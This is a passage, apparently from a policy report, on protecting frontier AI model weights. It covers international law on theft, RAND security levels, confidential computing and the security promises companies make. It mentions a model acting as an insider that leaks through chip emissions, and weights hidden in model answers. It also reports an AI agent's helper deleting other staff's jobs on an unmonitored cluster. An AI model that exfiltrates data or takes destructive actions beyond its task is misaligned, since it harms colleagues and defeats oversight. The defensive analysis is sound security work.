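The test of control is strict. The United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and helped select their targets. In 1986 the ICJ held that this didn't make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had *effective control* of the operations in which they committed them. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal applied a looser test of *overall control* to an armed group, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to use that test for state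 responsibility.

Much of the public evidence about AI falls well short of that standard. American agencies allege only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the six companies' distillation, which doesn't amount to instruction or effective control. China's intelligence law requires organisations to support intelligence work, but that general duty doesn't show that anyone ordered a particular theft. State ownership isn't enough either, because a state-owned laboratory that steals a method for its own products is normally acting for itself.

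Contractors are the hardest group to classify. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of hackers whose websites the US Justice Department seized in August. They worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. That is good evidence of a business relationship, but it doesn't show which client, if any, ordered a given break-in. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that another Chinese contractor, i-Soon, carried out some intrusions at the request of security agencies and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell the agencies the stolen data. If that is right, a state could be legally responsible for one theft but not for another by the same employees in the same week. Buying the stolen data afterwards may not count as adopting the theft as the state's own act.

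Suppose investigators are 80 per cent confident in each of four findings: that the attack came from a particular computer, that a particular person was using it, that this person worked for an intelligence agency's contractor, and that the agency ordered this operation. If each figure assumes the earlier findings are correct, investigators can be only about 41 per cent confident that all four are correct (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That may justify stronger defences or a private warning, but it is weak support for a legal claim against a state.

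Governments may have better evidence than they publish, since revealing an intercepted call or a source inside an agency could mean losing that source. But the United Nations report warns that an attack's origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country, and adds that states should substantiate their accusations. AI could make attribution harder. Lee recounts how the security company Dream described a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. The attack took more than 2,500 personnel records, and Dream couldn't determine which AI model had run it. Investigators have also often used hackers' working hours and holidays to guess where they live, but software agents have neither.

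A victim that cannot show a state was behind an attack can sometimes accuse the state of failing to stop it. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. States disagree about how far this obliges them to stop hackers. The UN report says that states "must not use proxies" for wrongful acts, but only that they "should seek" to stop private hackers on their territory.

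### One file, four thieves

Suppose someone copies a frontier model's weights from an American company's server and takes them to a country that belongs to the WTO but not to the Budapest Convention. How the law treats the theft depends heavily on who committed it, even though nothing is damaged and the company's records look the same whoever did it.

| Thief | Main international rule | Forum | Remedy |
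|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | Sovereignty, which states interpret differently; the 2015 promises if the aim was commercial | Diplomacy; the ICJ only if both states consent | Protest, expulsions, sanctions; compensation in theory |
| Contractor | The same, if it acted on a state's instructions or under its control; otherwise criminal law | Diplomacy or American criminal courts | Sanctions, seizure of websites, charges against people who may never face trial |
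| Criminal gang | No treaty obliges its host to punish the break-in until the UN convention binds that state | Criminal courts in either country | Arrest if a member travels, or if the host chooses to act |
| Rival company | TRIPS Article 39 | Civil courts; the WTO if the host country offers no proper remedy | Damages, and an order to stop using the model |

If a foreign intelligence service is known to have stolen AI technology from an American company, the theft is easy to attribute to the state in law, because the service is a state organ. It is harder to find a rule of international law that the theft broke. If it did break one, the American government could take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally be illegal but are allowed in response to another state's unlawful act. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must aim to make the other state comply with the law, not to punish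 it. Breaking into the service's server to delete the stolen copy might qualify.

If a quiet intrusion breaks no rule, as Britain's view of sovereignty implies, then stealing a file may be lawful. Breaking in to delete the stolen file may also be lawful, provided it doesn't amount to force or coercion. Whichever view of sovereignty applies, deletion does little good once the service that stole the file has made a second copy.

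A company can't sue a state at the International Court of Justice, and national courts usually give foreign governments immunity from such claims. The company therefore depends on its own government to act, and that government may prefer to protect a trade deal or an intelligence source.

The gang breaks the clearest rules, since its members have committed a crime in the United States and probably in their own country too. But an American warrant has little effect if that country's government won't cooperate. Membership of the Budapest Convention would help, though the convention still lets a country refuse to extradite its own citizens and consider prosecuting them itself.

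The rival company is the only thief the victim can sue with much hope of recovering money, especially if it has offices or sales in a country whose courts will enforce the judgment. To prove the theft, the victim would need to obtain the rival's model or find a witness, and a watermark in the weights would help. If the rival bought the file from the gang, Article 39 still applies as long as the rival knew or plainly should have known where the file came from. If the intelligence service gave the rival the file, the theft also looks like the commercial favour that the 2015 promises were meant to rule out.

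The victim's legal position is therefore strongest against the rival company and weakest against the intelligence service, the thief most able to use the model for large-scale hacking or military research.

### The case for new rules

Supporters of new rules can point out that a government that steals a model to increase its own power may break no treaty or agreed customary rule. It may also break neither of the 2015 promises, which cover only theft meant to help companies. If states see such a theft as a serious threat, some agreement on which acts are unacceptable could make an overreaction less likely.

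Governments also share an interest in keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, is a possible template. Its parties must protect certain nuclear material, help recover it if it is stolen, and punish the thieves. It doesn't require them to stop spying on each other. A similar treaty on AI could set minimum security standards for the most dangerous models and require states to warn each other when a model is stolen.

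Smaller steps wouldn't need a treaty. The American and Chinese governments could use their new incident channel to report a theft by a private group, or could promise not to sabotage the systems that keep a model under control. The eleventh UN norm, which bars attacks on computer emergency teams, is roughly similar because it protects people whose work benefits everyone without restricting other spying. The UN report allows for additional norms over time.

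### The case against them

Verification is the biggest obstacle to a treaty against stealing AI model weights. Inspectors can count missiles and look for large data centres, but a terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the weights also leaves the original unchanged, whereas stolen uranium is missing from its owner's stock, which makes a treaty on nuclear material easier to check. No government would let foreigners search its intelligence service's computers for stolen copies.

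Governments may also not want a ban on stealing AI secrets. In 2015 the US government said it didn't spy for commercial gain, which left it free to spy for national security. A rule protecting Anthropic's model weights from China would presumably also protect Chinese weights from the NSA. Each country's intelligence agencies want to know what the other's models can do, and some of that spying may even reassure them.

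A treaty's definition of the AI models it protects would quickly become outdated. The treaty could cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, but better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach the same ability. It could instead cover the most capable models of the day, but a stolen model might then lose its protection within a year, while it was still dangerous. If the treaty took five years to negotiate, it would also have to cover models that nobody could describe when talks began.

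Many rules already apply. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, stress that the UN convention is technologically neutral and that using AI doesn't by itself turn an act into a new crime. They want states to show what existing law fails to cover before adding offences. The European Union, Norway, Britain and New Zealand have called for similar restraint.

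Their caution is justified. China has proposed new offences covering intellectual property and the intentional spread of false information with AI, along with possible liability for companies that should have known criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism, the criminal use of AI and a catch-all for other harmful acts involving computers. Governments could use offences that broad against journalists or security researchers. American support for a general AI treaty also looks unlikely. At the Shenzhen meeting, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

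These objections to a ban on state theft are strong, but they are much weaker against cooperation on theft by private groups. A government can warn others that criminals have taken a model, and prosecute those it finds, without inspecting another country's spy agency. Cooperation is still difficult because it requires trust, since a warning reveals that a company has lost something valuable and perhaps how.

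Governments are due to meet at the UN in January 2027 to consider negotiating the protocol. The Chinese and Russian proposals that Anjum and Abdalla describe would give police more crimes to investigate and, in Russia's case, more surveillance powers, but they would not stop an intelligence service from copying a model.

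## Protective measures and what they cost

Because international law provides so little protection, companies have to make copying difficult themselves. For each security level, RAND's 2024 report lists the minimum measures its experts thought a company would need.

### Protecting the weights

The cheapest step is to keep fewer copies of the model's weights. Backups, versions saved midway through training and forgotten temporary files all contain them, and a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, they stay in a few central places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

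Encrypting stored model weights protects them from someone who steals a disk or breaks into the storage system, unless that person also has the key. It doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because ordinary chips have to work on decrypted weights.

Researchers still have to use the weights, and an insider, or a hacker with an insider's laptop, would try to take them that way. SL3 allows three kinds of access:

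- through functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer
- through any code the researcher likes, on a server that lets out very little data, for example less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year
- without restrictions, in a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody can bring in or take out a storage device

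Writing safe functions is harder than it seems. Even a function that returns a single weight could let an engineer copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

Two-person approval protects against a single bribed or hacked employee. At SL3, two people must approve any change to code that affects the weights' security. SL4 adds a waiting period of, for example, 24 hours. Without this delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' laptops could propose a change on one and approve it on the other while both owners were asleep.

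A limit on outbound traffic is meant to work even after an attacker has got past every other defence. At SL4, RAND recommends building the limit into the hardware, for example with slow cables, and suggests letting out no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. A thief who could first shrink the model tenfold would need only two years. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size. Brown and colleagues later compressed a small model 14-fold with little damage, which supports that advice.

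RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little disruption to normal work, while others expected them to disrupt a lot of work without preventing much theft.

### Checking and limiting people

Limiting access leaves fewer people to bribe, threaten or trick. If each person with access had a one in a thousand chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 63 per cent with 1,000 people, about 10 per cent with 100, and about 2 per cent with 20.

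At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code under an output limit, 50 work in the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Some experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, but others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The number matters less if even authorised staff can't easily take the weights out.

SL3 also requires background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Colleagues can provide warnings too. In a US Defense Department review of employees convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. The intern who swiped Linwei Ding's badge at Google while he was in China had also seen something odd, and might have reported it if such reports had been routine.

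Permissions at SL3 expire unless someone renews them. This limits the damage when a company forgets to close the account of somebody who has left or changed jobs.

### Suppliers and buildings

Both the unauthorised use of Mythos and Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic involved suppliers. Under SL3, no outside service would have access to the weights. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach other sensitive material would need security as good as the company's own. A small contractor may never meet that standard, so the practical answer is often to give it access to less sensitive material.

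Software is harder to control because AI developers build on free packages that depend on many other packages. SL3 requires a list of all installed software, and SL4 lets only reviewed programs run on devices with access. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review. A company at SL4 would therefore have to do extensive work to secure these platforms or write its own.

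Hardware needs checking too, including equipment that seems unrelated to AI. RAND's advice for SL3 extends to air conditioners, which is sensible given the breach at Target.

At the site, guards and locked doors stop intruders, and shielding stops eavesdroppers from picking up the signals that computers emit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that existing data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against this eavesdropping outside classified settings. It recommends starting from the US government's strictest general set of security controls and adding those that AI hardware needs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, examines how AI data centres differ from the scientific supercomputers that influenced their design.

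Disconnecting a network from the internet helps a lot but does not guarantee security. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One expert told RAND that isolated classified networks accidentally communicate with the outside about 300 times a year. SL4 therefore includes software that constantly tries to send data out, so that the security team finds such gaps before attackers do.

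None of this would stop an Iranian missile.

### From SL3 to SL5

Each level includes everything below it. The table shows how some of RAND's requirements grow.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed modules |
| Data going out | Limited for researchers who run their own code | Hardware limit on every connection | At most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, all of it reviewed |
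| Staff | Background checks and repeated screening | A programme like the one for American nuclear-weapons personnel; occasional integrity tests | Nobody works with the system alone; protection for executives and key staff |
| Suppliers | As secure as the company | Only reviewed software; audited hardware | In-house products or extremely reliable sources |
| Site | Two locked doors or checkpoints; hourly sweeps | Guards and digital systems on every route; no phones nearby | Armed guards; weekly device inspections |
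| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 or more, ten of them experienced with state attackers | Also a dedicated group searching for zero-days |
| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An *independent layer* is a defence that should hold even if all the others have failed. If layers are independent and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through two is 1 per cent, and through four 0.01 per cent. The chance is higher if the layers share a weakness, since a bribed administrator or a flaw in a widely used chip may get an attacker through several at once.

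The move from SL3 to SL4 changes daily work most. At SL3, a company mainly restricts the people and systems that handle the model weights. At SL4, the security team can veto products and network changes, and the company must prioritize preventing leaks over speed. At SL5, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair a broken critical system, even while the service is offline.

The SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month already looks too generous. It adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, enough for several heavily compressed copies of a one-terabyte model. The allowance is safe only if reviewers catch any stolen data hidden in it.

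### The 2026 standard for SL5

RAND's version of SL5 left much of the engineering undone. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, is trying to fill in the details. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead about 50 participants, who include AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and national security figures. The group published version 0.1 of its draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in March.

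The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, in order to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It is written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so a company's security staff would recognise much of it.

The design puts one vault inside another. The outer one, called a *Red Zone*, follows the American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with radio shielding, and windows are banned unless safety rules require them. People enter through two successive doors that are never open at the same time, and they can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

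Computers in the Red Zones form a network with no outside connections. It contains *Weight Enclaves*, the only places where a protected model's weights are allowed. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and the hardware limits how much data can leave. Researchers can experiment more freely in the rest of the network, which may also run experiments that AI models have designed. This should slow work down less than a single strict vault would.

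Secure chips will probably take the longest to put in place. The draft calls for each chip to prove its identity, isolate its memory from the rest of the server, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist tampering. Designers have to build in these features before manufacturing begins, so a developer can't get them quickly once a model turns out to be dangerous.

The enclaves also need shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. The shielding is partly meant to prevent eavesdropping by states. The draft also considers the possibility that an advanced model could act as a kind of insider, sending messages by varying its own chips' emissions.

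Version 0.1 leaves some difficult questions to later work:

- how slow the outbound links should be
- how to train one model at several sites when enclaves may not connect over a network
- whether suitable chips will be available in time
- how to screen people from outside the United States to an equivalent standard
- how to recognise doctored training data and malicious instructions, which current methods can't do reliably against sophisticated attackers
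- whether a company's certification of its own site gives real assurance

Self-certification seems especially weak for a building meant to protect against a leading state, because the company's security chief would be judging a building the company had already paid for. A government inspector, by contrast, could refuse to approve it.

### Keeping weights secret while they run

Normally, anyone who fully controls a server can read what is in its memory. *Confidential computing* is designed to prevent this, using a protected area of the hardware known as a *trusted execution environment*. A typical arrangement works as follows:

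1. The chip holds secret keys that the rest of the server can't read.
2. Before sending any weights, the owner asks the chip for a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. This check is called *remote attestation*.
3. If the report is correct, the owner sends the weights in a form that only the protected area can decrypt.
4. The protected area runs approved code and releases only the model's answer.

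If everything works, a hacker who takes over the server or a dishonest administrator at a cloud company sees only encrypted weights. But the owner still has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, who control its keys and built-in software, and the people who approve the code. If that code has a flaw that lets weights out, the hardware will run it anyway. The SL5 draft also warns that a hijacked server could combine several harmless-looking operations into one that leaks data.

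The best-known weakness of confidential computing is physical access. An AI chip's computing cores have to work with unencrypted data, and RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attack. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys they could fake the attestation that Nvidia's confidential AI chips rely on. The attack requires access to the machine, which is a serious obstacle for a distant criminal but much less of one for a state that can bribe a technician.

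A *secure weight module* would be stricter. Banks and internet companies already keep important encryption keys in sealed devices that can use a key but never reveal it. RAND proposed building similar devices for whole models. Users could query the model inside and perhaps do limited further training, but the hardware would have no command for releasing the weights, so even the company's chief executive couldn't extract them.

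RAND considers a hardware module that holds the model far more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 it knew of no existing device. An encryption key is tiny, but a frontier model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, so engineers would have to work out how modules could share this data safely and how to train or update a model inside them. RAND also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of an American cryptography standard that has only four levels, so that requirement needs rewriting. A module also cannot prevent distillation, because whoever is copying the model uses answers the module is supposed to give.

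*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects, drawing on more than 20 leaders and specialists. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. Neither made the top six for cost-effectiveness, which is consistent with the hardware being promising but expensive to develop. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessment, so the paper's support for more testing calls for more caution than its ranking of hardware.

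### Protecting know-how

A vault is much less useful for protecting algorithmic insights. For these, RAND's 2026 report relies on compartmentalisation, which becomes stricter at each level from ISL2 up. ISL1 and ISL2 consist largely of good ordinary security. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme against insider threats and separate sections of the network. A company could start on all of this now without greatly changing how it works.

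At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting and face limits on travel and on whom they talk to. Suppliers would see only part of the work. These rules affect far more people than the rules for protecting model weights do.

Compartmentalisation could greatly slow research. RAND cites evidence that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that pace, a company would become eight times as efficient in two years, but less than five times as efficient if compartmentalisation slowed its progress by a quarter. Secrecy would have to protect a very valuable lead to make up for the lost progress.

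It makes sense to protect a few exceptional discoveries strictly and leave most research unrestricted. But this would only work if managers recognised those discoveries before they spread.

### A vault with millions of customers

A company that sells access to its model has to send data out all day. If each customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 50 gigabytes a year for a one-terabyte model would be enough for about 4,600 customers. A million customers would receive 30 gigabytes a day, which adds up to the size of the whole model every 33 days.

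An attacker inside the system could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, as Brown and colleagues assumed. A company could run many separate systems, each with its own limit, but an attacker who controlled several could combine the pieces. The company could also inspect the answers for hidden data, though a careful attacker would try to make them look normal.

The SL5 draft reduces outgoing traffic by keeping the model's written-out reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only the final answer. But it assumes the model is much larger than the answers sent out, and says companies need other controls if this isn't true. It also forbids outside connections to the whole protected network, so ordinary internet customers couldn't use an SL5 model.

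A developer could keep its newest model in the vault for research and sell older ones from normal data centres. That might be reasonable for a model with dangerous hacking skills, but it would cost a lot of revenue. It would also limit the most capable models to a few companies and governments, and outside scientists couldn't examine them. Secure modules could give more people access, which is why RAND wants them for public services at SL5.

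### Who pays

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the US government to own the centres and run them with private partners, after testing the ideas in small prototypes. The estimate doesn't separate the cost of security from that of chips and power, which a developer would need anyway.

Staff are a smaller but permanent expense. Under RAND's 5 per cent rule, a company with 5,000 employees needs 250 security staff at SL3, well above the roughly 100 that RAND gives for SL4. If each costs $500,000 a year, the annual total is $125 million.

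Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security if left alone, because others bear much of the harm from a theft and a company that spends heavily may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. The public also remains at risk if one company slows down to protect its model and a rival with a similar model doesn't, because a foreign intelligence service can steal the rival's model instead.

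Security measures slow researchers down. RAND found that many common ways of working, including popular tools for studying what happens inside a model, require full access to the weights and so break its SL3 rules. Safety researchers use these tools, so strict security could slow work meant to make models less dangerous. The isolated room partly solves this problem, but only 50 people may use it.

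Staff also give up privacy. The SL5 draft calls for all staff to complete a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. Employees in more sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts and travel and accept closer monitoring, and those who guard the weights would face restrictions after they leave. The draft notes that laws in California and Illinois may limit some of the monitoring. Strict secrecy agreements could also discourage employees from warning the public about a dangerous model, so companies should make clear which disclosures remain allowed.

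Reporting rules and background checks burden foreign staff most. Someone with parents in Shanghai or Tehran has more contacts to report than someone with family in Ohio, and an American investigator will find it harder to check their past. A company may be tempted to stop hiring such people, but it would lose good researchers and treat many honest ones as suspects. Nationality is also a poor test of loyalty. The spy Robert Hanssen was an American whom the FBI had vetted. Judging people by what they can access and what they do is fairer, and harder for a hostile state to evade by recruiting a local.

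### Whether to aim for SL5 now

The main argument for starting early is that a company won't have time to build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip after discovering that its newest model is dangerous. Nevo therefore recommends developing the tools now, though not necessarily using them all. The SL5 Task Force wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, which is believable only if the data centre and chips already exist.

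The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without such an effort, SL5 will probably be achieved after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. An effort that starts only once the danger is proven could then come too late.

These four sources are less independent than they look. Nevo is an author of the two RAND reports and *AI Security Priorities*, and the Task Force took its goal from RAND. Their agreement therefore supports the plan less strongly than agreement among four unconnected teams would.

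Some of RAND's experts doubted, with good reason, that any company can keep out a leading state determined to get in. Such a state can plant an employee, tamper with a chip at the factory and keep trying for years. The SL5 draft says that private companies can't vet their staff well enough against such an opponent and may need the government's help. That help creates another risk, because an agency that vets a company's staff and tests its defences also learns a lot about how to get in.

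A defence can be worth having even if it eventually fails. A theft that takes two years instead of two months gives the thief an older model and the company more chances to notice. Strong protection also forces a state to commit its best people and tools, which it can spare for only a handful of operations a year. The same defences would help against the state's many lesser operations.

These doubts are therefore a stronger reason not to promise that SL5 will work than not to prepare for it. They are also a reason to keep up cheaper measures. Most of the known cases involved suppliers or ordinary staff access, both of which a company can address at SL3. RAND recommends getting one level working well before spending heavily on the next, but starting early on anything that takes years. For a frontier developer, that would mean fixing supplier access this month while negotiating with chip designers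 about chips for 2029.

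## How well companies are protected and what governments require

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the security level RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Governments increasingly make AI companies describe their security, but mostly let them decide how strong it should be.

### The rating

The newspaper relied on two unnamed people who knew the results of security reviews. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Other outlets repeated the rating the next day (for example, Georgakopoulos, 2026, *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*), but they all took it from the same article, so their reports are not further evidence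 for it.

Press accounts describe the two companies as able to keep out cybercriminals but not governments. That would be true of companies at SL3, but "at or just below" SL3 could also mean that one or both haven't met the standard for stopping organised criminals.

The lower estimate comes from Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has since examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves. She told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She also thinks their spending on security doesn't match how they talk about risk.

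Anthropic disputes how the article characterised the reviews, and says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can read policies, talk to former staff and study known break-ins, but can't test whether a particular control works. However, reviewers without access would miss some of Anthropic's weaknesses as well as some of its defences, so the reviews could be either too harsh or too lenient.

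The rating agrees with an earlier one. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written in the months after the Mythos breach, put frontier companies at roughly SL3 and found that Anthropic was ahead of that level in places. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on some machines, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but through network settings instead of the hardware that SL4 requires. A company can have several SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3 because of one neglected supplier.

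Even a full SL3 rating would mean less now than it did in 2024, because AI has made criminals more capable.

### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic has its own scale, with names easily confused with RAND's. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out *AI Safety Levels* (ASL), which require stronger protection for more dangerous models. The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

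A critical post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes the list of attackers that ASL-3 security should stop under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The list includes activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, except for sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. It includes state hackers only if they use broad techniques and don't target Anthropic in particular.

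The company repeated these limits in its 186-page risk report of August 2026. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the appendix on model weights. State attackers who chain together new zero-days remain out of scope, and Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

Anthropic and its critics agree on the most important point, that a capable state could probably steal the company's models. They disagree about whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below SL3, a difference that matters a great deal for defending against criminals but hardly at all for defending against the Chinese or Russian intelligence services. Anthropic's statement about other developers deserves less weight, because Anthropic has no more access to Google's internal systems than RAND had to Anthropic's.

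The appendix lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, hardware security keys and hourly renewal of powerful cloud logins. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, but redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six. Publishing the caveats would help attackers, but without them readers can't assess the problems with those six controls.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. The company is also making distillation and anonymous use more difficult, so someone who wants Claude without its safeguards has more to gain from stealing the weights.

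Two incidents in the report show how the controls work in practice. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. No automatic monitoring covered the employee's use of AI or the agent's helpers. One helper deleted many of other people's jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record that could confirm this. An attacker who had taken over the same agent to copy files would have had no reason to delete anything.

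The other incident involved contractors who exploited a flaw in a data-labelling platform to obtain a login key for several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but by then Mythos had been reachable for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This may be the same incident as the Discord group's use of Mythos that April. If so, the 90-minute figure is hard to reconcile with press reports that the group still had access two days after Bloomberg's story.

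Anthropic has published more about its own failures than its competitors have, so it looks worse than it might in a fair comparison. Governments that want companies to keep disclosing their failures should be careful not to punish them for doing so.

### Watching for spies

In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warns investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff. It also says that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company and that it expects this to continue. Constantin (2026) quotes the passage in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

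Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence that anyone has applied it. The sentence about fake applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, and a company can face penalties for misleading investors. But that sentence doesn't show who sent the applicants or whether any were hired.

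Constantin summarises another *Financial Times* report on how AI companies guard against spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the NSA, Paul Nakasone, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where it develops its most advanced AI.

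These are sensible measures against visitors, planted employees and people who read over shoulders. They cost little compared with a shielded data centre and help protect algorithmic insights as well as weights. None of them would have stopped Cathedral, whose testers entered Anthropic through business software in October.

### Promises and who checks them

Most leading developers have promised in writing to protect their model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, found commitments to weight security in 11 company policies. The promises differ mainly in how precisely they describe the attacker.

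Google DeepMind, which builds Google's frontier models, makes the most precise recommendations. Its Frontier Safety Framework matches RAND security levels to particular dangerous abilities. The 2025 version recommends SL2 for a model that could help substantially with a chemical or biological attack, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Google presents these levels partly as recommendations to the whole industry, because protecting one company's model achieves little if a rival protects a similar model poorly.

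The Chinese company Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The table lists its pledge with the 2025 policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and with Anthropic's current standard.

| Company | Promise | Attacker covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protection for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 | Criminals, activists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state hacking | Anthropic, with a procedure for outside review |
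| OpenAI | Security controls for models of "High" capability, and further ones during development at "Critical" | No particular class | An internal safety group; the framework also calls for outside security audits |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's dangerous abilities | From lone professionals to most ordinary state operations | Google |
| Meta | For the most dangerous models, protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | No particular class | Meta |
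| xAI | Security that prevents theft of critical model information | Motivated attackers without a state behind them | xAI |
| Z.AI | Investment in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights | Insiders; others unspecified | Nobody named |

Only Google's policy includes plans for a state that deliberately targets the company, and only for models with the most dangerous abilities. Meta's wording would allow the company to skip a measure because it costs too much. Z.AI publishes the weights of many of its models, so its promise matters mainly before release.

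As the last column shows, the companies mostly check themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review of risk reports. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company and can ask for such a review, had not requested one for the August report (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). An outside auditor could have examined the six redacted caveats without publishing them.

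Unlike most of the others, OpenAI's framework usefully requires stronger protection during development for any model that has reached "Critical" capability, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, whether or not the company releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises this principle but finds the details vague or missing.

Companies' promises to strengthen security as their models become more dangerous all depend on somebody deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that its pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". A company under commercial pressure can therefore put off expensive security by concluding, perhaps sincerely, that its new model isn't quite dangerous enough to require it.

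Broader safety ratings don't show which companies are best protected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. But it grades safety as a whole, so a company that guards its models badly could still score well by testing them thoroughly.

### What Europe, California and New York require

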